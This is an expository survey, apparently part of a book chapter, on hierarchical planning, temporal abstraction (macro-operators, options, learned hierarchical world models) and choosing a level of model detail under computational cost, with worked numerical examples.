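Some problems have no convenient intermediate goals. Korf (1985) observed that every known method for solving the 2 × 2 × 2 Rubik's Cube has to disturb pieces that are already in place. He therefore stored macro-operators, fixed sequences of moves that achieve the next subgoal and restore the earlier ones by the end. The agent needs one sequence for each situation it may face at each subgoal. With eight subgoals and ten situations for each, 80 stored sequences cover up to 100 million states.

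### From exponential to linear search

A planner can find intermediate goals by solving a simplified problem first. In *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving*, Knoblock (1991) showed that this can reduce search from exponential to linear in the length of the plan. Korf reached a similar result in 1987.

Montgomery and Durfee (1993), in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving*, rederive Knoblock's result. With *b* choices at each of *n* steps, a direct search checks up to b^*n* sequences. Suppose the agent instead solves an abstract problem of *k* steps, and each abstract step leaves a subproblem of *k* detailed steps, so that *n* = *k*². It then solves *k* + 1 problems of length *k*, which takes

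(√n + 1) · b^√n

The agent can also simplify the abstract problem, and simplify it again, until the top level has only *k* steps. The number of subproblems on all levels is then 1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *n*/*k* = (*n* − 1)/(*k* − 1), and each takes b^*k*. Since *b* and *k* stay the same for longer plans, the total grows in proportion to *n*. With three choices at each step, the numbers of sequences are:

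| Length of plan | Direct search | One abstract level | Many levels, *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 43 million | 405 | 135 |
| 64 | 3.4 × 10³⁰ | 59,049 | 567 |
| 256 | 1.4 × 10¹²² | 732 million | 2,295 |

Korf's analysis concerned hierarchies of macro-operators. Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, note that the planner in such a hierarchy adds detail only at the beginning and end of an abstract plan. A driver does this by using local streets only to reach the motorway and to get from it to the destination. Suppose a map has a million junctions, and five coarser maps have 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10. The agent makes five small searches near the start, five near the destination and one on the coarsest map. If each covers about ten junctions, the agent examines about 110 instead of up to a million. The work grows with the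 logarithm of the number of states. The number of states often grows exponentially with the length of the solution, and the work is then roughly proportional to that length.

Knoblock's result depends on five assumptions, which Montgomery and Durfee quote:

- The number of levels grows with the logarithm of the plan's length.
- The plan at each level is *k* times as long as the plan above it.
- All subproblems are the same size.
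- The final plan is the shortest possible, or at most a fixed multiple of that length.
- The agent backtracks only within a subproblem, and never has to change an earlier subproblem or a higher level.

If the 12 steps are split into stretches of 1, 1 and 10, the agent has 59,055 sequences to check, compared with 243 for three stretches of 4. According to *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning*, the assumptions would be hard to guarantee in general.

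The Tower of Hanoi puzzle meets all of them. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. At the most abstract level, the planner considers only the largest disk, which needs one move. The next disk has to move out of the way first and back on top afterwards, so adding it makes the plan three moves long. Each further disk roughly doubles the plan's length. Montgomery and Durfee timed a planner on this puzzle and found that abstraction reduced the growth of its running time from exponential to linear in the length of the solution. Even linear growth means a great deal of work, though, because 20 disks take 1,048,575 moves.

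The size of the saving also depends on how the agent would otherwise search. In *Abstracting the Tower of Hanoi*, Knoblock (1990) found an exponential saving over breadth-first search, which explores the whole space, but a smaller one over depth-first search, which follows one line of moves and backtracks only when it fails.

### When an abstract plan can't be filled in

A hierarchy has the downward refinement property if every abstract solution to a solvable problem can be filled in to give a detailed one. The agent then never has to return to a higher level. Without this property, a robot might choose a route through a building, plan most of the details and then discover that a door on the route is locked. It then has to choose another route and plan its details.

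Bacchus and Yang calculate the expected work when this can happen. In their model, each abstract plan has *B* possible refinements at the next level down, and *p* is the probability that a given plan can be refined. The table shows results from their formulas for a 64-step plan with six levels, *k* = 2, three choices at each step and *B* = 10.

| Probability that a plan can be refined | Expected work |
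|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5,000 |
| 0.5 | 248,000 |
| 0.75 | 376,000 |
| 0.9 | 251,000 |
| 0.99 | 33,000 |
| 1 | 567 |

The work is greatest when *p* is in the middle of its range. If *p* is low, the agent has to try many plans, but most of them fail early. If *p* is close to 1, few plans fail. In between, plans may fail only after the agent has filled in most of their details. When *p* is between 1/*B* and 1, the work grows by a factor of roughly *p* · *B* with each extra level, in addition to the growth in the plan's length.

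These formulas overstate the expected work if refinements succeed or fail independently, as the model assumes. They give a doomed plan (one that cannot lead to a complete solution) the same chance of surviving another level as any other plan. But with ten independent refinements and *p* = 0.5, a plan that survives one level almost always leads to a complete solution, so doomed plans nearly always fail at the next level. Correcting for this brings the expected work to about 1,100, only about twice the 567 for a hierarchy with downward refinement.

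The large figures are more realistic when many refinements fail for the same reason. Suppose a robot's battery can't last for a trip to the far building, but the planner checks the battery only at the lowest level. If the plan has ten refinements at each of four levels, the planner may try 10⁴ = 10,000 detailed versions that all run out of charge. Checking the battery at the top level could avoid this. Bacchus and Yang similarly recommend hierarchies in which the chance that a plan can be refined rises towards the bottom, because a nearly complete plan is then unlikely to fail.

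In their experiments, abstraction made search more efficient only when most abstract plans could be refined, and in other hierarchies it sometimes slowed the planner. Even the highest figure in the table is tiny compared with 3⁶⁴ sequences, but a practical planner without a hierarchy rarely searches every sequence, and using a hierarchy adds work of its own.

### Choosing which details to leave until later

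*Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning* (Knoblock, 1994) describes ALPINE, a program that builds a hierarchy from the definition of a problem. ALPINE assigns each fact about the world to a level using two main rules: facts that a single action changes go on the same level, and an action's preconditions go no higher than the facts it changes. If these rules link several facts in a circle, ALPINE puts them all on one level.

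With the resulting hierarchies, filling in a plan never undoes what the abstract plan achieved. For a robot that moves boxes between rooms, doors are usually a detail, because the robot can open them on the way. If the goal is to close a particular door, ALPINE can produce a different hierarchy. In Knoblock's tests, ALPINE built each hierarchy in 0.3 to 4.5 seconds of processor time, and the planner then found shorter solutions with much less search. However, ALPINE doesn't guarantee that an abstract plan can be filled in.

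Even downward refinement doesn't guarantee a good plan. *Planning with Abstraction Hierarchies can be Exponentially Less Efficient* (Backstrom and Jonsson, 1995) constructs a problem that works like a column of paired switches, all off at the start. The switches in the bottom pair move freely. In every other pair, switch A moves only when both switches in the pair below are off, and switch B moves only when both are on. The goal is to turn on both switches at the top.

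An agent that starts with A can turn it on immediately, then turn on the pair below, which lets it turn on B. An agent that starts with B has to turn on the pair below first, then turn that pair off again before it can turn on A. This doubles the work at every level. With 40 switches, the first order takes 40 actions and the second takes 2,097,150. Hierarchies for both orders have the downward refinement property, and ALPINE chooses between them arbitrarily. Backstrom and Jonsson also prove that it is NP-hard to choose among ALPINE's possible orders so that the planner can find a shortest plan.

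### Options

The plans so far consist of actions with certain effects. For a Markov decision process, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) gave the standard definition of a temporally extended action, which they call an option. It has three parts:

- a set of states in which the agent may start the option
- a policy for choosing actions while the option runs
- a probability, for each state, that the option stops there.

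An agent could start the option "go to the coffee machine" anywhere on the machine's floor, follow the corridors and stop at the machine. An elementary action is an option that always stops after one step.

To plan with an option, the agent needs to know how much reward to expect while it runs and where it is likely to end. Let R(s, o) be the expected discounted reward from starting option *o* in state *s* until it stops. Let P(s′|s, o) be the sum, over every possible duration *t*, of γ^*t* times the probability that the option stops in *s*′ after exactly *t* steps. If V(s′) is the value of the state where it stops, the value of choosing the option is

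R(s, o) + Σ P(s′|s, o) · V(s′)

This calculation has the same form as the one for an elementary action. Suppose a robot pushes a stiff door until it opens. Each push has a reward of −1 and succeeds with probability 0.8, and γ = 0.9. Then R is −1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.2) = −1.22, and P is 0.9 × 0.8/(1 − 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.878. If being on the other side is worth 50, the option is worth −1.22 + 0.878 × 50 = 42.7. If the other side later becomes worth 80, the agent can reuse R and P without reasoning about individual pushes.

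Options can also reduce the number of sweeps that dynamic programming needs. Suppose a robot can move one square left or right in a corridor with a reward only at the right-hand end and 40 other squares. If the robot starts by giving every square a value of 0, the effect of the reward spreads by one square per sweep, so planning takes 40 sweeps of 40 × 2 evaluations, or 3,200. Adding the option "move ten squares right, or to the end" reduces this to four sweeps of 40 × 3 evaluations, or 480. Working out the option's model takes another 355 steps of simulation, but the robot can reuse the model when the size of the reward changes. If the starting values are too high everywhere, planning still takes 40 sweeps, because the robot keeps overestimating the short moves.

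An option's model has to account for how long the option may take. Abel studies a simpler version, the expected-length model, which loses some accuracy because it uses only the average duration. For example, if an option takes either 1 or 19 steps with equal probability and γ = 0.9, the correct average discount factor is 0.52. The expected length is 10 steps, which gives 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35, so the agent would undervalue what comes afterwards.

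Options resemble the macro-operators that Doan and Haddawy added to DRIPS in *Generating Macro Operators for Decision-Theoretic Planning*. A plan with fewer actions is faster to evaluate, because each action multiplies the number of possible results. In the thrombosis model, Doan and Haddawy combined a non-invasive test and the seven-day wait after it into a single action. If the patient has a clot in the thigh, the test detects it with probability 0.95, and part of the clot reaches the lungs during the wait with probability 0.25, so both happen with probability 0.2375.

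The test has five branches and the wait has six, but only 11 of the 30 combinations are possible. For instance, a patient can't have a thigh clot during the test and start the wait without one. Evaluating an action with even 11 branches repeatedly takes a lot of computation, so Doan and Haddawy also merge branches. Merging speeds up evaluation but widens the probability intervals.

### Solving a repeated subproblem once

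Working out an option takes computation, so an option saves more overall if the agent can use it in many places. Wen et al. (2020) studied when this kind of reuse reduces the computation needed for planning. They divide the states into regions and treat two regions as equivalent if they have the same transitions and rewards. Planning takes less computation if the regions are small, most of them are copies of a few types, and each has few exits.

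Suppose a building has 100 identical rooms in a 10-by-10 grid. Each room has 25 squares and a door in each wall, and a robot can move in four directions. One sweep over all 2,500 squares takes 10,000 evaluations. The robot can instead work out four options for a single room, one for reaching each door, which takes 4 × 25 × 4 = 400 evaluations per sweep. It then plans only over the 180 doorways between rooms. It can reach at most six other doorways directly from each one, so a sweep over the doorways takes at most 1,080 evaluations. A sweep at both levels therefore takes at most 1,480 evaluations instead of 10,000, and values spread across the building in fewer sweeps.

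If all the rooms were different, computing their options would take 100 × 400 = 40,000 evaluations per sweep. The agent would then do more work than with the flat method unless it could reuse the options for later tasks. More exits also reduce the saving, because the agent needs more options for each room and has more doorways to compare.

One option for each exit may not be enough if actions are unreliable. On a slippery floor, a robot heading for one door may slide out through another. Its best route then depends on how good or bad the other exits are, and those values can differ between rooms that are otherwise identical. A near-optimal plan therefore requires options that suit the exit values the robot faces.

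### What larger steps can cost

An agent that plans only with options may be unable to form the best plan. A robot that always moves ten squares at a time can't stop at an office 13 squares away. Sometimes the loss is small. If the robot can only plan routes through the centre of each room, its path may be slightly longer than necessary. But if none of its options stops beside a charger, the robot may be unable to finish a long trip.

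The agent can avoid this loss by keeping the elementary actions alongside the options, but then it has more choices at every step. An agent with four elementary actions and six options has ten choices per step. If three options in a row reach the goal, it has to search 10³ = 1,000 sequences instead of 4¹² ≈ 16.8 million sequences of 12 elementary actions. If none of the options helps, it has to search 10¹² sequences of 12 steps, about 60,000 times as many as without the options.

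A useful set of options therefore has to be small and well chosen. Jinnai and co-authors (2019) prove that it is NP-hard to find the smallest set that lets dynamic programming finish within a given number of sweeps, even if every action is deterministic. A world with 100 states has 9,900 options that lead from one particular state to another, and there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose five of them. Abel's thesis, which includes this work, also describes approximation algorithms.

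### Learned hierarchical world models

Researchers have also built programs that learn models with larger time steps from experience. *Learning Hierarchical World Models with Adaptive Temporal Abstractions from Discrete Latent Dynamics* (Gumbsch, Sajid and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early example, THICK. Its lower level is a neural network that predicts what happens at the next moment. Part of the network's internal state, called the context, changes only rarely, because training penalises changes to it. In a simulated door-opening task, for instance, the context changes when the robot grabs the handle.

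THICK's upper level skips the moments between these changes. It predicts the situation just before the next change, how long it will take to get there and how much reward will accumulate on the way. The model of an option predicts much the same quantities, but in THICK the network learns where each step should end. A planner can search over a few high-level steps, take the first predicted situation as a subgoal and use the lower level to reach it. It repeats the high-level search only when the context changes. Gumbsch and colleagues report that, on tasks that require many steps, this works better than planning with a flat model.

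In *Efficient Exploration and Discriminative World Model Learning with an Object-Centric Abstraction*, GX-Chen, Marino and Fergus (2025) build their model from objects instead. An abstract state lists the items in a scene and an attribute for each one, such as whether a potion is "in the world" or "in inventory". A high-level action, called a behaviour, specifies an item and its new attribute. The agent carries out a behaviour with a policy made of elementary actions, so behaviours can be described as options. An abstract step ends when the abstract state changes, or after a fixed number of elementary steps if it doesn't.

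The model predicts only whether a behaviour will succeed, which is much simpler than predicting every pixel of the next image. It gives the item its new attribute if the behaviour succeeds and treats the state as unchanged if it fails. Ten items, each with one of four attributes, have 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible combinations, but there are only 40 behaviours, most of which are impossible in any given state.

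To reach a goal, the agent treats the states as points on a map and each possible behaviour as a road between them. Each road has length −log *q*, where *q* is the probability that the behaviour succeeds. Adding these lengths is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the shortest route is the one where every behaviour is most likely to succeed in sequence. Dijkstra's algorithm finds this route.

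That sequence may not be the quickest. Three behaviours that each succeed with probability 0.95 have a combined probability of 0.86, so the planner chooses them over a single behaviour with probability 0.8. But if a failure changes nothing, the agent can try again. On average, the single behaviour then takes 1.25 attempts and the sequence of three takes 3.16. If every attempt takes the same effort and the goal is worth that effort, an agent that maximizes expected utility should choose the single behaviour.

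GX-Chen and colleagues tested the method on crafting games and on MiniHack, a set of dungeon games in which rewards are hard to find. Several standard learning methods using elementary actions made little progress in MiniHack after 50 million frames. With the object-based states and behaviours, all the methods they compared reached reasonable scores. Their own method needed about a tenth as much experience as the next most efficient, Dreamer-v3, which learns a more general world model.

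The main experiments started with the objects already identified and with policies for the behaviours, so these comparisons leave out much of the work of building the hierarchy. The researchers show separately that an agent can learn the policies by trial and error and learn to identify objects from labelled examples. They measure efficiency by the number of frames the agent needs to learn from. A method that needs fewer frames may still use more computation on each decision, so the results show that the hierarchy greatly reduces the experience needed, but not how much planning time it saves.

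## Choosing the level of detail when computation has a price

An agent with a hierarchy of classes still has to decide how far down the hierarchy to go. A finer model usually leads to a better choice, but it takes longer to evaluate, and the delay may be costly because a patient gets worse or a faulty machine keeps running. The agent can judge a level of detail *z* by

net value of z = EU(the option it would choose at level z) − cost of deliberating at level z

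with both terms in the same unit. If a coarse model leads to an option worth 70 and costs 2 to evaluate, and a fine model leads to one worth 74 and costs 9, the agent does better with the coarse model, by 68 to 65. The first term is the option's true expected utility, as the agent would calculate it with unlimited time, and may differ from the coarse model's estimate.

### Refine, coarsen or act

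*Dynamic Construction and Refinement of Utility-Based Categorization Models* (Poh, Fehling and Horvitz, 1999) proposes a rule for adjusting the level of detail step by step. Its example is a milling machine that monitors itself with sensors. At the top of the hierarchy, the machine is either within its normal limits or outside them. If it is outside them, the cause may be a tool failure, a sensor failure or a transient state, such as the tool entering the workpiece. A tool failure may be chatter (heavy vibration), wear or breakage.

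Refining a model is useful only if it can change what the agent does. If the agent already has the correct average utility of every option in every class, splitting a class without using new information doesn't change its choice. The finer model helps when it lets the agent work out what the sensor readings imply about each member of the class, or when it adds remedies that suit a particular member.

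At each step, the agent considers splitting one class into its members or merging several classes into the class above them. The net value of a change is

gain in the expected utility of the chosen action − increase in computing cost − cost of making the change

Suppose the tool has failed with probability 0.6, and chatter and wear are equally likely causes. The agent can reduce the depth of the cut, which is worth 100 if the cause is chatter and 20 if it is wear, or replace the tool, which is worth 30 for chatter and 100 for wear. The two remedies do equally well in every other state. Without splitting the class, the agent values the shallower cut at 60 and replacement at 65 if the tool has failed, so it replaces the tool. If a finer analysis of the readings would identify the cause, the agent could get 100 whenever the tool has failed. Splitting the class therefore gains 0.6 × (100 − 65)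 = 21. The other figures in the table are also illustrative.

| Change | Gain from a better action | Increase in computing cost | Cost of the change | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split tool failure into chatter and wear | 21 | 8 | 2 | 11 |
| Merge three kinds of sensor failure | −1 | −5 | 2 | 2 |
| Split transient state into tool entry and tool exit | 3 | 6 | 2 | −5 |

The agent makes the change with the highest net value, recalculates, and acts when no change has a positive net value. Here it splits the tool failures, then merges the sensor failures if the figures for merging them haven't changed. If the situation becomes urgent and all computing costs triple, splitting the tool failures has a net value of 21 − 24 − 6 = −9, and merging the sensor failures has a net value of −1 + 15 − 6 = 8. The agent then uses a coarser model and acts sooner.

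This rule considers only one change at a time, so it can stop too early. Splitting a class may achieve nothing by itself but make a second, very useful split possible. Suppose the computation for each split subtracts 5 from the agent's net gain, and the first split adds nothing but allows a second that adds 20. The agent will stop before the first split, although making both would give a net gain of 10. Poh and colleagues suggest looking two or more steps ahead when no single step seems worthwhile. With six possible changes at each step, the agent would have to evaluate up to 36 sequences of two changes or 216 sequences of three.

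They also give a version for uncertain deadlines. If the deadline arrives before the finer model produces an answer, the agent has lost time and must still act on its old recommendation. Suppose refinement that finishes in time gains 21 units of utility but loses 10 to delay, while an unfinished attempt loses 8. With a 70% chance of finishing, refinement has a net value of 0.7 × (21 − 10) − 0.3 × 8 = 5.3. If the chance is below about 42%, the agent should act immediately.

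In Poh and colleagues' demonstration, the milling machine begins with two classes, "within limits" and "out of limits", and takes no action. When its sensors detect louder noise and more variable cutting forces, it switches to six classes and reduces the cutting depth to 0.5 mm. It returns to two classes once the readings change. Poh and colleagues give no figures for the costs or gains, so the demonstration illustrates the rule but doesn't show how much it saves.

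### Deciding how to decide

To calculate the gain from refinement exactly, an agent generally has to evaluate the finer model, which is the work it was trying to avoid. It can estimate the gain instead, but estimating also takes computation. The agent could first consider whether the estimate is worth making, then whether that question is worth considering, and so on without end.

Sometimes an agent can decide whether to keep refining by calculating a bound that takes little computation. If it stops DRIPS early, it knows the most utility it could lose by stopping, and it should stop if that is less than the utility it would lose by computing one more refinement. But it still needs a rule for when to calculate the bound.

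Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian addressed the regress in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) by judging the agent's whole program instead of each deliberation. For a given machine, set of environments and utility function, a program is bounded optimal if no other program for that machine has higher expected utility. The utility depends on what happens in the world, so it already reflects any harm from acting late.

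For example, a robot might face routine problems 80% of the time and hard ones 20% of the time. Evaluating a coarse model subtracts 1 from the robot's utility and leads to choices worth 90 on routine problems and 50 on hard ones. Evaluating a fine model subtracts 15 and leads to choices worth 92 and 85, respectively. The robot can also run a test, which subtracts 2, to find out which kind of problem it faces.

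| Program | Routine problems | Hard problems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the coarse model | 89 | 49 | 81.0 |
| Always use the fine model | 77 | 70 | 75.6 |
| Test first, then use the coarse model for routine problems and the fine one for hard ones | 87 | 68 | 83.2 |

The third program is the best of these. If the test cost 5 instead of 2, that program's average would fall to 80.2 and the robot should always use the coarse model. The robot never has to decide whether to run the test, because its program either includes the test or doesn't.

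The standard itself involves no regress, because it defines which program is best regardless of whether an engineer, a learning process or evolution finds it. A designer searching for that program still faces the regress, since they have to decide when to stop searching. But the designer searches only once, while the robot may use the program thousands of times.

The best program may still be very hard to find. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if, on all sufficiently complex problems, it would do at least as well on a machine faster by some constant factor as the best program does on the original machine. This makes it much easier to prove that a program is good enough. But a program that needs a machine 1,000 times faster can qualify, so the size of the factor matters in practice.

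### Putting a price on information

Another approach charges the agent for how closely its actions depend on the state. Genewein and Braun (2013), in *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities*, derive classes of states from such a charge. The agent chooses its probabilities of acting so as to maximize

E[U] − (1/β) · I(S;A)

Here S is the state the agent observes and A is the action it takes. E[U] is the agent's average utility over all states:

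E[U] = Σ p(s) · p(a|s) · u(a, s)

In this formula, p(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* when it observes state *s*, so the agent may randomize. I(S;A), the mutual information between state and action, measures how much the action reveals about the state:

I(S;A) = Σ p(s) · p(a|s) · log[p(a|s) / p(a)]

where p(a) is how often the agent takes *a* overall. With natural logarithms, the unit of information is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The mutual information is zero if the agent acts the same way in every state. If there are two equally likely states and the agent always takes a different action in each, it is one bit.

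The number β sets the price. Each nat of information costs 1/β units of utility, so an agent with a high β can afford to respond to details and an agent with a low β can't. The best probabilities satisfy

p(a|s) = p(a) · e^(β·u(a,s)) / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities for each state add up to 1. The agent therefore starts from its overall habits and shifts towards the actions that are best in the current state. The higher β is, the further it shifts.

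Two states belong to the same class if the agent responds to them with the same probabilities. The agent can use less information only by making its responses to different states more alike, so classes form as β falls.

Genewein and Braun illustrate this with two equally likely tasks and four actions. The names in this table describe what each action does well.

| Action | Utility in task 1 | Utility in task 2 |
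|---|---|---|
| Specialist for task 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Specialist for task 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Generalist | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Useless | 0 | 0 |

With β = 100, the agent always uses the right specialist and gets a utility of 1. With β = 1, it uses the generalist in both tasks and gets 0.7. It then no longer needs to know which task it faces, so the two tasks form one class.

As the price of information, 1/β, rises, the agent at first keeps using the specialists but chooses the wrong one more often, then switches abruptly to the generalist at about 0.55. Just before the switch, the formula for the best probabilities has the agent still choosing the right specialist about 86% of the time. This uses 0.29 nats of information, which cost 0.16, so the net value is 0.86 − 0.16 = 0.70. The generalist gives the same net value without using any information.

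In a second example, the actions are patterns of black and white cells on a 3 × 3 grid, and there are three tasks. Task 1 rewards each black cell if one row and one column are completely white, so the best patterns have four black cells. Task 2 gives a reward of 4 to any pattern with exactly four black cells. Task 3 rewards each black cell if the total is even, so the best patterns have eight.

With β = 10, the agent treats tasks 1 and 2 alike. Of the 126 patterns with four black cells, it uses only the nine that are also best for task 1. Merging these tasks saves information without losing utility. With β = 0.1, the agent also uses these nine patterns for task 3, which loses utility because they are worth 4 there instead of 8.

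*Hierarchical State Abstractions for Decision-Making Problems with Computational Constraints* (Larsson, Braun and Tsiotras, 2017) extends the method to sequential decisions. A robot crosses a 4 × 4 grid with obstacles and can switch to a coarser view in which each block of four cells is one state. Each move carries a penalty of 0.55 in the fine view and 0.15 in the coarse view, and hitting an obstacle carries a penalty of 10. The table shows the value of the robot's policy from the starting cell, both when its default behavior is fixed in advance and when the robot also adjusts that behavior to suit its tasks.

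| β | Value with fixed habits | Value with adjusted habits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4.22 | −4.22 |
| 5 | −4.35 | −4.27 |
| 0.5 | −7.39 | −4.33 |
| 0.05 | −11 | −10.5 |

Good habits nearly make up for a lack of information at β = 0.5, but not at β = 0.05. As β falls, the robot plans more in the coarse view and repeats the same action in many states. The researchers supplied the blocks and lowered the penalty for moving between them, so the robot chose between given levels of detail rather than discovering the blocks itself.

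### Maps with more detail in some places

In later work, the level of detail varies across a single map. *Q-Search Trees* (Larsson, Maity and Tsiotras, 2019) begins with a square map in which each cell has a probability of containing an obstacle. The program can leave a square whole or divide it into quarters, divide any of those quarters again, and so on. A large empty area can remain one square while the area around a wall becomes many small ones.

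The program maximizes the information that the squares carry about obstacles, minus 1/β times the information needed to say which square the robot is in. If the robot is equally likely to be in any quarter of a square, specifying the quarter takes two bits. For a square that contains the robot with probability *p*, the net gain from dividing it is

p · (information gained about obstacles − 2/β)

If one quarter of a square is full of obstacles and the other three are empty, dividing the square gains 0.81 bits, so it is worthwhile when β is above about 2.5. If the four quarters have obstacle probabilities of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, dividing the square gains only 0.0145 bits and is worthwhile only when β is above about 138. If all four quarters are alike and uniform inside, the program never divides the square.

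A program that divides a square only when that division is worthwhile by itself will miss some useful detail, as the short-sighted rule for the milling machine does. Suppose obstacles fill the black squares of a 4 × 4 chessboard. Each quarter of the board is half full, so the first division reveals nothing about where the obstacles are. Dividing the quarters as well reveals the position of every obstacle. The two rounds together gain one bit and use four, so they are worthwhile when β is above 4, but the program doesn't make them because the first round gains nothing by itself.

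Larsson and colleagues solve this problem by working upwards from the smallest squares. For each square, their Q-tree search adds the net gain from dividing it to the total gains of its quarters, ignoring any negative totals. It divides the square if the result is positive. With β = 5, the chessboard's first division has a net gain of −0.4, but dividing the four quarters adds 0.15 each, so the total is 0.2 and the search divides the board. The researchers prove that this search finds the best map of this type for any β.

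The user can also tell the program where the robot is likely to go. In a test on a map of 128 × 128 cells, the program then added detail only in that region and left the rest coarse.

### Bits and running time

The information charge has a serious weakness as a model of computation, because bits don't measure running time. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, even if the question is whether a long logical formula can be true, which is NP-hard to decide. Copying a list of 1,000 random binary digits conveys 1,000 bits but takes only about 1,000 simple steps.

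The charge also leaves out the work of finding the best probabilities. The standard algorithm starts with a guess for p(a), uses it to calculate p(a|s), uses that to improve p(a), and repeats until the probabilities converge. It needs the utility of every action in every state. In the treatment example, that means 96 look-ups, which would already be enough to find the best treatment for each illness. Genewein and Braun acknowledge that the method can take a lot of computation and that their framework doesn't include the computation needed to find p(a).

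An agent's information may be limited for reasons other than computing power, such as noisy senses or a small sample of data. Bits are a suitable measure of such limits. If a robot's camera can transmit only ten bits per second, no amount of computation will let the robot's actions depend on more information from the camera than that.

Their other reply describes a procedure in which information does affect running time. The agent draws an action at random from its overall habits p(a), accepts or rejects it based on how good it is in the current state, and repeats until it accepts one. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely states, each with its own best action, and the agent accepts only that action. It needs 1,000 draws on average, and its choice carries about ten bits. With ten states, it would need ten draws on average, and its choice would carry about 3.3 bits. Each additional bit therefore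 doubles the average time, while the formula's penalty rises by the same amount with each bit. An agent that could look up the right action in an index would need far fewer steps in either case.

Larsson, Maity and Tsiotras (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Abstractions for Planning in Agents with Computational Constraints*, planned routes around obstacles on simplified versions of a 128 × 128 map. Averaged over 200 random pairs of starting points and destinations, a map with 15% to 18% as many squares as the original was enough to find a route that avoided all obstacles. Finding a route within 30% of the lowest possible cost required about 70% as many squares as the original.

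The second figure probably understates how good the coarse routes are, because the planner counts every cell in a large square toward a route's cost, even cells the robot wouldn't cross. Counting them all also guarantees that the calculated cost of the best route never rises as the map becomes more detailed, and that a safe route never turns out to be blocked.

Larsson and colleagues then timed the whole process, including building the map from scratch, on grids of three sizes. On the 128 × 128 grid, finding a safe route on a coarse map took less time than searching the full map for the best route. On a 512 × 512 grid, abstraction saved time as long as the coarse map had fewer than about 65% of the original's squares. Using fewer bits therefore saved time for this planner, but these results don't establish how much time each bit saves in general.

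### When a hierarchy repays its cost

If an agent makes *N* decisions with the same hierarchy, building it is worthwhile only if

N × (computation saved per decision − utility lost per decision through coarser choices) > cost of building the hierarchy

All three amounts have to be in the same unit. In the treatment example, filling in the grouped table takes 96 look-ups, and grouping the illnesses then saves 60 look-ups per decision. If each look-up lowers utility by 0.01 units, building the table lowers it by 0.96, and the agent saves 0.60 on each decision.

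| Average loss from coarser choices | Net saving per decision | Decisions needed to repay the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 2 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 0.70 | −0.10 | Never |

The agent may also have to rebuild the hierarchy. The robot whose classes TUBA built, for example, needed new ones when its engineers changed their priorities. If such a change has a 10% chance of happening after each decision, a hierarchy lasts for ten decisions on average. With a loss of 0.50 per decision, the hierarchy saves 0.10 per decision, or 1.00 over ten decisions, which is barely more than the 0.96 needed to build it. With a 20% chance of change, it lasts for only five decisions on average and saves less than was needed to build it.

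If each look-up reduced utility by a tenth as much, using a hierarchy would save the agent only 0.06 per decision, so a hierarchy that lost 0.20 per decision would never be worth building. Faster computers therefore favour more detailed models when problems stay the same size. If problems also grow, the number of look-ups saved may grow faster than the utility lost per look-up falls.

The route-planning tests concern the least favourable case, *N* = 1, because the program built a new map for every route. Even then, the coarse map could save time overall, because the time needed to build it grows in proportion to the number of cells, while the time for a full search grows slightly faster. Larsson and colleagues nevertheless warn that in some real cases the search time saved may be less than the time spent building the map. A robot that planned many routes through the same area would save more.

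### How accurate the model has to be

An agent could avoid the computation a detailed world model requires by learning directly which action to take in each situation. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) show in *General agents contain world models* that such an agent must still have accurate information about its environment to achieve a wide range of goals that take many steps.

The agent acts in a world with finitely many states, where it can get from any state to any other and the probabilities of moving between states under each action stay the same over time. It always observes the current state and doesn't randomize its actions. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the workshop, then pick up the drill", or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth *n* is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every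 goal up to depth *n*, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible. For example, if the best agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8 and δ is 0.1, this agent achieves it with probability at least 0.72.

Anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch what it does can work out its environment's transition probabilities. If *P* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the error in the estimate is at most

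√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The method resembles offering the agent bets. Suppose a car skids with probability 0.3 when it brakes on ice. The observer gives the agent a goal it can achieve in two ways: skid at most *k* times while braking on ice 100 times, or skid more than *k* times. The agent's first action commits it to one of the two. A perfect agent commits to "more than *k*" for every *k* up to 29 and to "at most *k*" from 30 onwards. From the point where the agent switches, the observer can infer that the probability is about 30/100 = 0.3.

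The following table gives the largest possible error for a transition with probability 0.5.

| Depth of goals | Failure rate of at most 0.1 | Failure rate of at most 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.075 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.024 | 0.071 |

An agent that cares only about the very next state doesn't need accurate information about transition probabilities, because it can know which action is most likely to succeed without knowing how likely any action is to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect behaviour on such goals reveals nothing useful about those probabilities. If an agent's goals are deep enough, it must have accurate information about them even if it often fails. To halve the error in that information, an agent has to handle goals about four times as deep.

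The result leaves room for the agent to simplify its world model. With a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the possible error for a transition with probability 0.01 is about 0.015, so the agent may ignore that transition completely. This could be dangerous if the transition leads to a disaster. The theorem is only about whether the agent achieves its goals, so a disastrous failure counts the same as a minor one.

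The range of goals also determines which details matter. The theorem applies to agents that pursue goals about individual states. If an agent's goals concern only classes of states, and the states in each class have the same probabilities of leading to other classes, the same argument shows only that the agent must have information about transitions between classes. For example, a robot that never has to reach a particular side of a hallway needn't know how it moves sideways.

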